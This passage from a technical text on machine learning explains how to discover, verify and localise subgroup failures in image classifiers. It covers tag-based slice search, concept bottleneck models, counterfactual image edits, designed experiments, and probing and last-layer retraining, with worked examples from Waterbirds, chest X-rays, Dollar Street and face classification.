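### Starting from readable tags

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, reverse the usual order by describing the images before looking for groups. A tagging model first lists what each image contains, such as "grass", "snow" or "branch". For each class, PRIME then tries every combination of up to four tags, leaving out rare ones. It reports a combination S as a failure if three conditions hold:

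- At least s images have all the tags in S.
- Accuracy on those images is at least a points below the class average.
- Dropping any one tag from S raises accuracy by at least a set amount, such as 10 points for a pair of tags or 5 points for three.

The third condition removes tags that don't help identify difficult images. In one model, accuracy was 81.96% on all foxes, 47.83% on foxes standing in dry grass, and 35.29% on foxes in a zoo with a white object in view.

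Sometimes only a combination of tags identifies a severe failure. Accuracy on apes was 86% overall but 42% for images tagged "hang", "black" and "branch". On images not used in the search, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two, and 69% to 73% with any one. The low accuracy on these new images is stronger evidence of the failure than the original search result.

The descriptions can still be ambiguous. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "white" might refer to the fox, the snow or a wall. A general tagging model may also miss important features of medical images. PRIME will not find a cause that has no tag, while clustering might at least group the affected images.

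### Grouping by mistaken concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) criticises descriptions from outside models because they have no direct connection to how the tested model reached its answers. It instead uses a *concept bottleneck model*, which first estimates whether named concepts such as "medium size" or "lake background" are present, then predicts the class from those estimates alone.

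CB-SLICE first looks for concepts that strongly affect the wrong answers. If ĉᵢ is the model's estimated probability that concept i is present, and ŷ is its prediction, the score for an image is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × KL(ŷ with concept i absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ × KL(ŷ with concept i present ‖ ŷ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier. Suppose the model gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8 and "waterbird" a probability of 0.7. Setting the concept to absent lowers "waterbird" to 0.3, while setting it to present raises it to 0.75. The two divergences are 0.339 and 0.006, so the score is 0.2 × 0.339 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.07. A concept that never changes the prediction scores zero.

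The method then clusters only the misclassified images, using the estimates of the high-scoring concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which cluster an image belongs to, and shows whether the model judged each concept correctly. This separates two kinds of failure:

- **The model gets a concept wrong.** In one Waterbirds slice, it mistakenly judged landbirds to be medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so it answered "waterbird".
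- **The model gets the concepts right but the class wrong.** Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two digits, with 90% of the pairs of ones coloured red. It recognised both ones in the uncoloured pairs but gave the wrong sum, because it had rarely seen that combination.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the water alone does not explain which ones it got wrong. Size may be a second misleading feature that worsens the background's effect.

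These explanations are closer to how the model makes its predictions, but someone must supply or generate labels for the concepts, and a cause missing from the list of concepts cannot appear in any description. An investigator with an ordinary network would also have to train a new concept bottleneck model, which may fail for different reasons than the original.

### Testing hypotheses about individual objects

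An object detector draws boxes around objects and names them. It can find nine cars in a photograph and miss the tenth, so labelling the whole image "wrong" hides where the problem is. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines individual objects and errors.

A language model suggests hypotheses about what might make the task difficult, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and adds others based on captions of the actual images. A vision-language model then scores how well each hypothesis fits each object, from 0 to 1. If a hypothesis describes a real failure, errors should become more common as the score rises. To test this, the method keeps objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a line of error against score in a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

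The group "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" was accepted this way. Separate tags would describe that resemblance poorly. Very distant cars were rejected because their errors showed no consistent trend, and there were too few examples to judge cars hidden behind trees.

Taking the steepest slope makes false discoveries more likely, especially in small windows. If a window has five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, and the detector gets only the two highest-scoring ones wrong, the slope is 30. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a correction for testing many hypotheses. It performed about as well as the slope and seems the safer choice.

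Zhang and colleagues' benchmark uses more than 12,000 images and 42 failure types that three researchers defined, half for detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects). *Precision@10* is the share of the ten images or objects most typical of a discovered slice that belong to the matching known slice. For detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and the best competing method, which searches combinations of tags, scored 0.63. But the benchmark replaces every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. Real data also contain scattered errors with no common cause, so false discoveries are probably more common in practice.

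Benchmark scores also depend heavily on the setup. On Waterbirds with an ordinary network, Domino has a Precision@10 of 0.53 in tests by Konforti and colleagues and 1.00 in those reported by Zhang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew the validation images from the training set, which has far fewer waterbirds on land than the usual validation set. When the failing subgroup is rare, results are likely to be closer to the lower figure.

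### Household photographs and income

People can also label the factors themselves. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects, such as soap, toothbrushes and sofas, from homes across a wide range of incomes. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial recognition systems and one trained on public data on these photographs. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

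"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" suggested that the objects in the failing images looked different or appeared in unfamiliar places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. It also found that popular training datasets had few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. These datasets often came from searches for English words, and the same search in Hindi returned visibly different pictures.

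Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, looked for more specific factors. Annotators compared about 14,000 of the photographs with three typical images of the same object and marked what was different, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour and texture. For each factor, Gustafson and colleagues then calculated

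[P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

In low-income homes, the factors most associated with errors were texture, occlusion (something partly hides the object) and darker lighting. Each factor's value shows how much more common it is among errors than among all images, and a value of 1 means twice as common. CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7% from high to low incomes, and its values were 0.88 for texture and 0.76 for occlusion. Convolutional networks, transformers and other designs had similar weaknesses.

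Texture, as the annotators marked it, cannot explain most of the income gap. They marked it in 10.2% of the low-income images and 2.0% of the high-income ones. Even if CLIP got every texture-marked image wrong and all the others right, the accuracy gap would be only 8.2 points, about a third of the actual gap.

Gustafson and colleagues also tested a network trained to rely less on texture. Its accuracy on texture-marked images from low-income homes was 29.3%, compared with 25.2% for a standard network. This is better evidence than the association alone. But texture-marked images are only about a tenth of the low-income images, so the 4.1-point gain adds just 0.4 points to accuracy on low-income images overall.

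Part of the gap could also come from the labels. DeVries and colleagues note that some pictures labelled "refrigerators" show pots used to keep food cool. Annotators in the later study disputed the label of 18.1% of the images. A second group of annotators rejected about half of those labels, and the share was similar for annotators from the region where the photograph was taken and those from elsewhere. That makes regional differences in word meaning a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that labels are equally accurate for rich and poor homes. Comparing the share of disputed labels between income groups would be a simple check.

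These results cover systems from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

### Why a description is only a hypothesis

An accurate description of the failing images can still point to the wrong cause, because features occur together. Front-to-back X-rays are more common among sicker patients, and unusual textures tend to occur with lower incomes, different materials and darker rooms. The slice search that linked a performance gap between men and women to chest drains raised the question of whether the drains caused the errors or only occurred alongside them.

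The images in a cluster may also have less in common than the cluster's description suggests. Rezaei and colleagues measured distances between CLIP vectors of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Pairs that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than random pairs 34% of the time. A cluster can therefore leave out many images that have the feature in its description and include many that lack it.

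Searching through many groups makes chance findings likely. With 100 tags, there are about four million combinations of up to four. If a model's true accuracy is 82%, a random set of 30 images has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of scoring 50% or lower, so about seven in 100,000 independent sets would score that low. Most tag combinations have too few images to evaluate, and many of the rest overlap, so the number of chance findings is hard to calculate. Testing the selected slices on new images avoids the need for this calculation.

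People and software can also come up with convincing but unsupported explanations for a slice. For one group of misclassified women's faces, automatic methods suggested the keywords "native" and "man", which Konforti and colleagues consider wrong explanations. Rezaei and colleagues cite studies on how hard it is to produce good descriptions, including *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson and colleagues, 2023), a human evaluation of slice discovery. Someone who sees ten images from a slice may notice three with pacemakers and forget to check how many correctly classified images have one. A person proposing a cause should therefore see correctly classified images too, without being told which images the model misclassified.

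### Confirming a slice on new images

An investigator can check the fox slice, for example, as follows:

1. **Turn the description into a rule.** "Most of the ground behind the fox is dry grass" is clear enough for two people to apply independently. "Natural-looking background" is not.
2. **State the prediction in advance.** This includes the comparison group, the smallest gap that would matter and the number of slices to be tested. Here, accuracy on foxes in dry grass should be at least 20 points lower than on other foxes.
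3. **Collect new images.** They must not have played any part in training, in the search or in writing the rule. For medical images, they should also come from new patients.
4. **Apply the rule without seeing the model's answers.** People should do this, because the tagging or image-text model that produced the description could repeat its own mistakes. If two annotators often disagree, the rule needs rewriting before the test continues.
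5. **Compare accuracy and correct for the number of tests.** If the true accuracies are 48% and 82%, about 27 images in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. PRIME found 132 failures in one search, and testing all of them with a strict correction would require about 66 images per group. For a gap of 10 points instead of 34, this rises to about 670.
6. **Try to break the description.** The investigator compares foxes in dry grass with foxes in green grass, at a similar distance and in similar light. If the gap disappears, distance or lighting may be a better explanation than the grass.

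If the gap remains, the slice is real and the description helps predict errors. The investigator can then test whether the network depends on the grass by replacing it and leaving the fox unchanged.

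## Does the model depend on that feature?

Replacing the grass behind a fox produces a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of an image meant to differ in only one feature. The fox, its pose and the camera stay the same, so any difference in the model's output must come from the grass or from something else the edit changed. Most of the work is ruling out these side effects.

### Measuring the response

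Let xᵢ be an image with the suspected feature, xᵢ′ the same image without it, and s the model's score for one class. For the n pairs from group g, the average change in score is

D(g) = (1/n) Σ [s(xᵢ) − s(xᵢ′)]

The *flip rate* R(g) is the share of those pairs for which the model's final answer differs between the two versions.

The two measures can disagree. With a threshold of 0.5, a score that falls from 0.95 to 0.65 leaves the answer unchanged, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it. Rises and falls also cancel out in D but not in R. Neither measure shows whether the answers improved, so the investigator should also count how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong ones became right.

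The choice of pairs also affects the result. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) trace the influence of visual cues through networks trained on Waterbirds and on a similar dataset of cars. They keep only pairs in which removing the cue lowers the score by a set minimum. This filter suits their purpose, but it would exaggerate the average drop in a test of whether the model depends on the cue. They also discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left obvious artefacts, which is sensible in any such test.

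### Equal dependence and unequal results

A model can respond to a feature the same way in both groups and still perform worse on one of them. In the earlier example of the treatment device, suppose there are 100 diseased men and 100 diseased women, and an editor makes two versions of every X-ray, one with the device and one without. In each group, the model detects the disease in 90 patients with the device and 60 without it, and removing the device never turns a miss into a detection. The flip rate is then 30% in both groups. But in the unedited X-rays, 50 of the men and 30 of the women have a device, and this difference alone produces the 6-point gap in sensitivity.

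If the editor only removes existing devices, the flip rate should be calculated over the patients who had one. Here, 15 answers change among the men and 9 among the women. Dividing by all 100 patients in each group would give flip rates of 15% and 9%, which would wrongly suggest that the model relies on the device more in men. Dividing by the 50 men and 30 women who had a device gives 30% for both.

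A low flip rate does not guarantee a small gap either. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited the apparent sex of people in CelebA photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair. A standard network changed its answer on 10.3% of the pairs. Training it to represent both versions of a face in the same way cut this to 2.5%. But on the unedited test images, the gap between the sexes grew from 47.1 to 51.0 points. (This gap is the largest difference in how often the network gives a particular answer to men and women with the same true hair colour.)

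Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex in the photographs but was meant to stay the same in the edit. When they edited hair length instead, the flip rate was 15.3% for the standard network and 20.4% for the one trained to ignore sex. They also trained a network to imitate the average of the standard network's representations of the two versions of each face. This network was about 2.5 points less accurate than the standard one, but its flip rate was 4.4% for sex and 10.9% for hair length, and its gap was 13.2 points. Someone who tested only the effect of sex would have chosen the network with the 51-point gap instead.

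### Four ways to change a feature

Every editing method changes something besides the intended feature. A control edit should have the same side effects but leave the feature alone, so that the investigator can subtract the control's effect from that of the original edit.

| Method | What else it changes | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Masking or cropping | Adds an artificial patch, or alters the framing and scale | Mask an equally large area without the feature, using several fills |
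| Pasting onto another background | Leaves cut edges, mismatched light and missing shadows | Paste the object onto a different background of the original kind |
| Rendering in a simulator | Makes the whole image look rendered, and one setting may alter several factors | Change a setting that should not matter, and measure every factor in the output |
| Editing with a generative model | May alter contrast, texture and features that usually accompany the edited one | Edit an unrelated feature, or run the editor without requesting a change |

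**Masking.** *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks can misclassify an image when a small part of it is masked, regardless of which part. In an example that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, a network classified a randomly masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. A vision transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches, mostly kept its original prediction or predicted something still visible. If masking a pacemaker lowers a disease score by 0.20 and masking the same area of ordinary tissue lowers it by 0.15, only about 0.05 of the drop is evidence that the model depends on the pacemaker.

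The fill also matters, because a black patch may itself resemble something in the training data. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore places cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. Cropping leaves no patch, and researchers have used it to remove breast tissue from chest X-rays. But enlarging the cropped image to the original size makes everything left in it bigger.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds can test whether a model depends on the background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs and vehicles. One network was 96.3% accurate on the original photographs, 89.9% when the background came from a different image of the same class, and 75.6% when it came from a random class. Of the roughly 21 percentage points lost, about 6 were therefore due to the pasting or the change of scene,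 and about 14 to the misleading background.

The result also depends on which backgrounds the investigator picks. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary backgrounds cause errors.

A simulator can change lighting, position and background separately, so it can easily render many images that differ in only one of them. But a model that ignores a rendered shadow may still rely on real ones. Comparing the model's errors on rendered and real images with the same settings is a reasonable way to check whether the result holds for real images.

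**Generative editing** can change more than the requested feature, because image generators learn which features occur together. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that ordinary data do not determine what the edited image should look like, even with a causal diagram of how the features affect one another. More training images of the same kind therefore can't guarantee a correct edit.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in chest X-rays. When an existing method was used to remove a collapsed lung, it also removed the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Removing signs of COVID-19 also changed the letters that mark the left or right side of the image. The paper's own method uses one mask for the area to edit and another for the area to preserve.

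One study edited images to remove the collapsed lung but keep the drain, which changed the right answer and left the suspected shortcut in place. The editing produced 628 images with a drain but no collapsed lung, compared with 16 in the real test set. A classifier trained on data in which the two usually occur together was 93.3% accurate on the real test set and 17.9% accurate on the edited images.

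Another classifier, which had learned to outline both the collapsed lung and the drain, served as a control for editing artefacts. It scored 93.7% on the real test set and 81.7% on the edited images, so artefacts that would confuse any classifier can't explain most of the original classifier's 75-point drop. The control's 12-point drop could come from imperfect edits or from some remaining reliance on drains.

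Editing an unrelated feature is another useful control. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) found that an attractiveness classifier responded to edits that made skin paler, but not to edits that added a necklace. If the classifier had been reacting to traces of the editing software, it should have responded to the necklace edits too.

Investigators can also check whether an edit has side effects on other attributes. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) edits one attribute at a time in 1,000 images and records how much CLIP's rating of every attribute changes. CLIP may share the editor's associations between attributes, so human judges are safer. Jung and colleagues had five people review each of their 720 edited pairs from CelebA and kept the 230 that at least three reviewers judged correct. Other reviewers then found that the apparent sex had changed as intended in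 96.5% of the pairs. But they checked for unwanted changes only in hair colour and smiling, so they could have missed a change in hair length.

### A designed experiment with many factors

Testing one suspected feature at a time is slow when there are many. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, borrows a method from statistics that varies several factors at once. It sorts the factors that cause trouble into two types:

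- **Type I** is a coverage failure. The model does worse at values of the factor that were rare or absent in training.
- **Type II** is a spurious dependence. The factor should not matter for the task, but it has a statistically significant effect on the model's loss.

A factor that meets both definitions counts as Type I because the method restores missing coverage first. In the terms used earlier, Type I corresponds to a rare or missing attribute and Type II to a shortcut.

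The experiment relies on balance. If every value of one factor appears equally often with every value of the others, a difference in average loss between its values can't come from the other factors' own effects. For each factor, Sarkar calculates

F = (variation in loss between the factor's values) / (variation in loss within each value)

with both terms adjusted for the number of values and images. F is about 1 if the factor has no effect on average loss. This shows which factors matter, but not which type they are. To identify Type I factors, the investigator must also know which values were missing from training and check whether the model does worse on them.

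Testing all combinations of five factors with two values each would take 32 images. Sarkar proposes a design with 8, in which three factors take every combination and determine the values of the other two. This design doesn't separate each factor's own effect from the joint effects of two others, although the paper says it does. With the values coded as +1 and −1, the fourth factor is the product of the first two, so its effect can't be distinguished from their joint effect. The published results avoid this flaw because Sarkar ran the tests on larger balanced sets.

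The main experiment used dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, with two biases planted in 30,000 training images. Squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and all the shapes appeared in only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. A network trained to name the shape classified every training image correctly but only 49.9% of balanced test images. The table gives F on a separate balanced set of 5,000 images.

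| Factor | F before repair | F after repair | Type assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 219.7 | 8.3 | None (the shape is the right answer) |
| Orientation | 45.9 | 20.3 | I |
| Size | 5.8 | 26.3 | None |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.0 | II |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |

Both planted biases appear in the table with the right type, but this is weaker support than it seems. Size and vertical position were also statistically significant before the repair, so they should also have been Type II under the paper's rule. An investigator who didn't know which biases were planted would have had no reason to choose horizontal position over size.

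F is low for horizontal position because even a network that judged only by position would correctly classify a third of the shapes on the left, a third in the middle and a third on the right. Its average loss would be the same everywhere, so F would be about 1. The method can therefore miss the kind of shortcut it is meant to find. Sarkar acknowledges that the method measures only the separate effect of each factor and may need extending where factors interact. Counterfactual pairs don't have this weakness, because moving a shape from left to right would change that network's answer every time.

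The repair depends on the type. For the Type I factor, Sarkar added 2,000 images with varied orientations. For the Type II factor, he generated 500 pairs that differed only in horizontal position and penalised the network for representing the two versions differently. Accuracy on the test set was as follows:

| Additional training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted images with the penalty | 75.1% |
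| The same images without the penalty | 79.0% |
| Random images from the balanced dataset | 82.4% |
| Images with every factor varied widely | 85.1% |

The untargeted images did better than the same number of targeted ones. Sarkar treats those two results as reference points because they draw on the full balanced dataset. But a simulator that can render the missing orientations can usually render a balanced dataset too. In this experiment, the diagnosis helped explain the failure but did not lead to the best repair.

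Another experiment, on outlining objects in rendered scenes, gave a similar ranking. The network's overlap with the correct outlines rose from 0.948 to 0.998 with the penalty, to 0.9995 without it, and to a perfect score with untargeted images. The paper classes background complexity as Type II, although every training scene had a plain background. A factor that never varies in training can't be correlated with the label, so this looks more like missing coverage.

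After that repair, F fell from 89.8 to 9.8 for the background but rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for the camera angle. Sarkar calls this *sensitivity transfer* and suggests that the network moved its reliance from one irrelevant factor to others. That may be right, but a very small effect of the camera angle can also produce a very large F. F is a ratio, and its denominator, the variation within each value, can become tiny when a network makes almost no errors. The increase in hair-length flips found by Jung and colleagues is better evidence of such a shift, because the flip rate does not have this problem.

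Sarkar also tested a faulty generator that changed two factors at once. Choosing a "rough" drawing style made objects 30% larger, and a "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. F was 7.1 for style and 3.6 for size with this generator, compared with 2.4 and 11.4 with a generator that kept style and size separate. The paper presents this difference as a way to detect a faulty generator. But F also fell by 4.1 for shape, which the fault did not affect, so the rise of 4.7 for style could be due to chance. And without the second generator for comparison, an investigator would see only a high F for style and might attribute an effect of size to style. Measuring object size in the images would be a more direct check.

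### Skin tone and errors in gender classification

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on any other group. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, asked whether skin tone itself was the reason. They collected 1,204 photographs of members of six parliaments, closely matching the original dataset, and tested IBM's classifier. It correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women, 98.5% of lighter-skinned women and over 99% of men.

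They found that skin tones in these photographs differed almost entirely in brightness, so they changed the brightness and kept the colour channels fixed. One method added a constant to the brightness values. The other matched the brightness distribution to that of another person's skin while changing the image as little as possible. The second method's results looked more realistic, but it took up to a minute per image.

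The classifier's score ran from 0 for "female" to 1 for "male". Lightening the faces of the 212 darker-skinned women changed their average score by between −0.013 and 0.015 with the simple method, and by between −0.071 and −0.003 with the realistic one (95% intervals). The simple method corrected the classifier's answer for 5 of these women, and the realistic one for 9. Darkening the faces of 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors with the simple method and two with the realistic one.

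Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone alone has a minimal effect. Their results rule it out as the main cause for this classifier, but "minimal" may understate its effect. The classifier originally misclassified 33 of the darker-skinned women, so the realistic edit corrected up to 27% of those errors. That would raise accuracy by about 4 points and close about a quarter of the 16-point gap with lighter-skinned women. The net gain could be smaller, since the researchers do not count the women who were misclassified only after their skin was lightened.

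Hair length was the next suspected cause, because 29 of the 33 misclassified women had short hair. The classifier was right for 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% for lighter-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among darker-skinned women (72%) than lighter-skinned women (46%). That difference accounts for only about 3 points of the roughly 15-point accuracy gap between the two groups, using the split between prevalence and behaviour described earlier, and the rest comes from differences in accuracy between women with the same hair length.

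To test hair more directly, Muthukumar and colleagues trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude it. The gap remained. In one version, accuracy was 66.3% for darker-skinned women and 80.6% for lighter-skinned women. They conclude that hair is not the driver either. But these new classifiers had to learn to do without hair, so the experiment shows only that a gap can arise without information about hair. It does not show how much the original classifier relied on hair.

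Finally, they looked for the smallest parts of a face that were enough for another network to answer "female". These were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks. They suggest that differences in facial structure and make-up cause the errors, but this is only a hypothesis because they did not change those features and observe the result.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, revisited the question using generated faces. They made 1,000 sets of eight faces, varying skin tone, hair length and gender within each set while trying to keep everything else the same. Human annotators rated the gender, skin tone, hair length, age and other attributes of every face. The researchers then removed images that were unrealistic or ambiguous, or that showed children or teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

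In one study, researchers tested two gender classifiers of their own on real photographs of parliamentarians and on generated faces. On the real photographs, both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but errors were more common for women with short hair. A regression that predicted errors from all the rated attributes gave the same result for skin tone, and found significant effects of hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and gender.

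The ratings mattered because the generator had side effects. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, which may be why long hair did not increase errors for men. The regression can adjust for beards, which the annotators rated, but not for earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed only after the annotation that the generator tended to add earrings when it made a darker-skinned face look female. The earrings could have made these women easier to classify and so hidden an effect of skin tone.

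Skin tone is unlikely to be the main cause, because the two studies agree on this despite using different classifiers and editing methods. They disagree about hair length, where the generated faces are better evidence because the same classifiers were tested on both versions. The gap on real photographs is still just as serious for the women affected. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data could also still be a cause, since adding them would bring in more varied hairstyles, make-up and facial structure. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, but they did not retrain a classifier to test this.

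### From a response to the gap

A positive result shows that the model responds to this change in these images. To show that the response accounts for the gap, the investigator also needs to know how common the feature is in each group's natural images. Let q be the share of a group's images that contain the feature, and d the number of percentage points by which accuracy on those images falls when an edit removes it. Removing the feature from every image would then reduce the gap between groups 1 and 2 by

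q₁d₁ − q₂d₂

In the device example, this is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 30, or 6 points, which is the whole gap. If removing the device lowered sensitivity by only 5 points, the result would be 1 point. With enough images, even that small an effect would be statistically significant, but it would leave five-sixths of the gap unexplained.

This calculation assumes that editing out the feature has the same effect as its natural absence. Patients whose device has been edited out of an X-ray were still ill enough to need one, so comparing them with all patients who never had a device would be misleading. A fairer comparison is with unedited X-rays of patients who have no device but similarly advanced disease. If the model detects the disease much less often in the edited X-rays, the edit has probably removed some signs of the disease too.

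Even if a feature accounts for the whole gap in a trained network, it may not be the root cause that the developer needs to change. The network could have learned to use the device because of a correlation in the training data, or because it had too few X-rays without devices to learn what the disease itself looks like. To tell these explanations apart, the developer has to change the training data, retrain the network and repeat the test on the same pairs.

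## Where inside the network does the failure arise?

Developers often can't retrain a finished network from scratch, but they may be able to change part of it. Which part to change depends on where the failure arises. Most image classifiers have two stages. A *feature extractor* turns the image into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the network fails on waterbirds on land, the representation may lack information about the bird, the final layer may not use that information, or information about the background may outweigh it.

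### Three faults with the same symptom

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to "waterbird", so a positive score means "waterbird". In the Waterbirds training set, a land background divides the odds of a waterbird by 19, and a network that has learned this subtracts 2.94 (the logarithm of 19) from the score when it sees land. If the bird itself adds 2, the total is −0.94, so the network gives "waterbird" a probability of only 28% even though it uses the information about the bird.

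If the final layer gives the bird no weight, the score is −2.94 and the probability is 5%. The result is the same if the representation contains nothing about the bird. The answer is "landbird" in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them by the group's accuracy.

*Ablation*, switching off or replacing part of a network to measure what depends on it, can narrow this down. Switching off the background raises the probability to 88% if the background was outweighing the bird, but only to 50% in the other two cases. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's representations, can then show whether they contain the information about the bird.

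| Fault | Probe for bird type, tested on land images | New final layer trained on balanced data | Background ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | Near chance | Little gain | No better than guessing |
| Information ignored | Accurate | Large gain | No better than guessing |
| Information outweighed | Accurate | Large gain | Large gain |

A real network can have a mixture of these faults, with some images failing for one reason and some for another.

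### Probing each group

To test for missing information, the investigator freezes the network, trains a linear probe to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and measures the probe's accuracy for each group. A linear probe suits this test because the final layer is also linear and can't recover the bird type if no linear probe can.

The probe can itself learn the shortcut. If 95% of the waterbirds in its training images are on water, it can score well by reading the background from the representation. Its training images should therefore show each kind of bird against land and water equally often.

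The test images also have to be new to both the network and the probe. Each representation in a common type of vision transformer has 768 numbers, and a linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labelling of up to 769 images, so perfect accuracy on the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set would not be evidence of what the network represents.

### Retraining only the last layer

If the probe finds the information, the developer can freeze the feature extractor and train a new final layer on images in which all groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in those images, so training should give it little weight. In the example, the background's contribution would rise from −2.94 to about 0.

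Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argue for this approach in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023). The earlier results from Yang and colleagues fit that claim. Rebalancing only the classifier helped with spurious correlations but not with rare attributes, and a final layer can't use features that the extractor never learned.

Some of the gain from retraining may come from the additional images rather than from their balance. To check this, the developer can train another final layer on the same number of new images in the original proportions and compare the two layers. Even successful retraining leaves information about the background in the representation, so the shortcut could return if someone later trains the final layer on ordinary data.

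### Encoded information need not be used

A probe can also look for the suspected shortcut, such as a patient's age in a chest X-ray network. If it predicts age well, that is tempting evidence that the network uses age, but it shows only that the network could. When a representation changes by a vector d, the score changes by

w · d

where w holds the final layer's weights. Suppose the representation has one number for signs of disease and one for age, and their weights are 1 and 0. A probe could read the age perfectly, yet changing it would never change the score.

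Some encoding of an attribute such as age is hard to avoid when the attribute is correlated with the label. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) used a public set of chest X-rays in which patients with pleural effusion had a mean age of 51.3 years and those without it 48.2. Even a representation that recorded only the presence of effusion would contain a little information about age.

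Linear probes predicted age from the representations of networks trained to detect three findings, with an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years. Always guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The networks trained to detect findings had therefore encoded some age information, though far less than the images contain.

### Varying the encoding to test for a shortcut

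To find out whether this encoding made the networks unfair, Brown and colleagues changed how much of it there was:

1. **Add an age output.** A second output predicts age from the same representation as the disease output.
2. **Scale its training signal.** A positive factor makes the feature extractor encode age more strongly. A negative one makes it remove information about age.
3. **Train a family of networks.** They used 25 factors and five random seeds for each, which gave 125 networks.
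4. **Measure encoding and unfairness.** A new linear probe measures how well each network encodes age. Unfairness is how much sensitivity and the false positive rate change with age.
5. **Correlate the two.** If the networks rely on age as a shortcut, those that encode it less should be fairer.

The unfairness measure is the average absolute slope of two logistic curves that relate the network's answers to patient age, one fitted to diseased patients and the other to healthy patients. If the average is s per year, the odds of a positive answer change by a factor of about e^(10s) over a decade of age. An average of 0.02 gives a factor of about 1.22, which would take a sensitivity of 80% to about 77% or 83%, depending on the direction of the slope.

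Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment on two altered versions of the X-ray data. They dropped images from one to widen the age difference between patients with and without effusion, and from the other to remove that difference. They also tested a network that recognises acne and other skin conditions. A negative correlation means that networks with a larger error in predicting age were fairer.

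| Task and training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation of age error with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, wider age difference | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | About 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

For effusion, the pattern is consistent with a shortcut, because the dependence grows when age predicts the disease better and disappears when age doesn't predict it. The amount of age encoding alone predicted the disparity poorly. Among networks whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on the balanced data and 47% per decade for those trained on the data with the wider age difference.

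The acne network encoded age strongly and performed unequally by age, but Brown and colleagues found no clear link between the two. They report the disparity as a fall in the odds of up to 53% per decade. On the scale they use for X-rays, it would be 78% to 113%, so the acne network was much less fair than the X-ray networks. They suggest the disparity may arise because acne looks different in older patients, or because the labels or images are worse for some ages.

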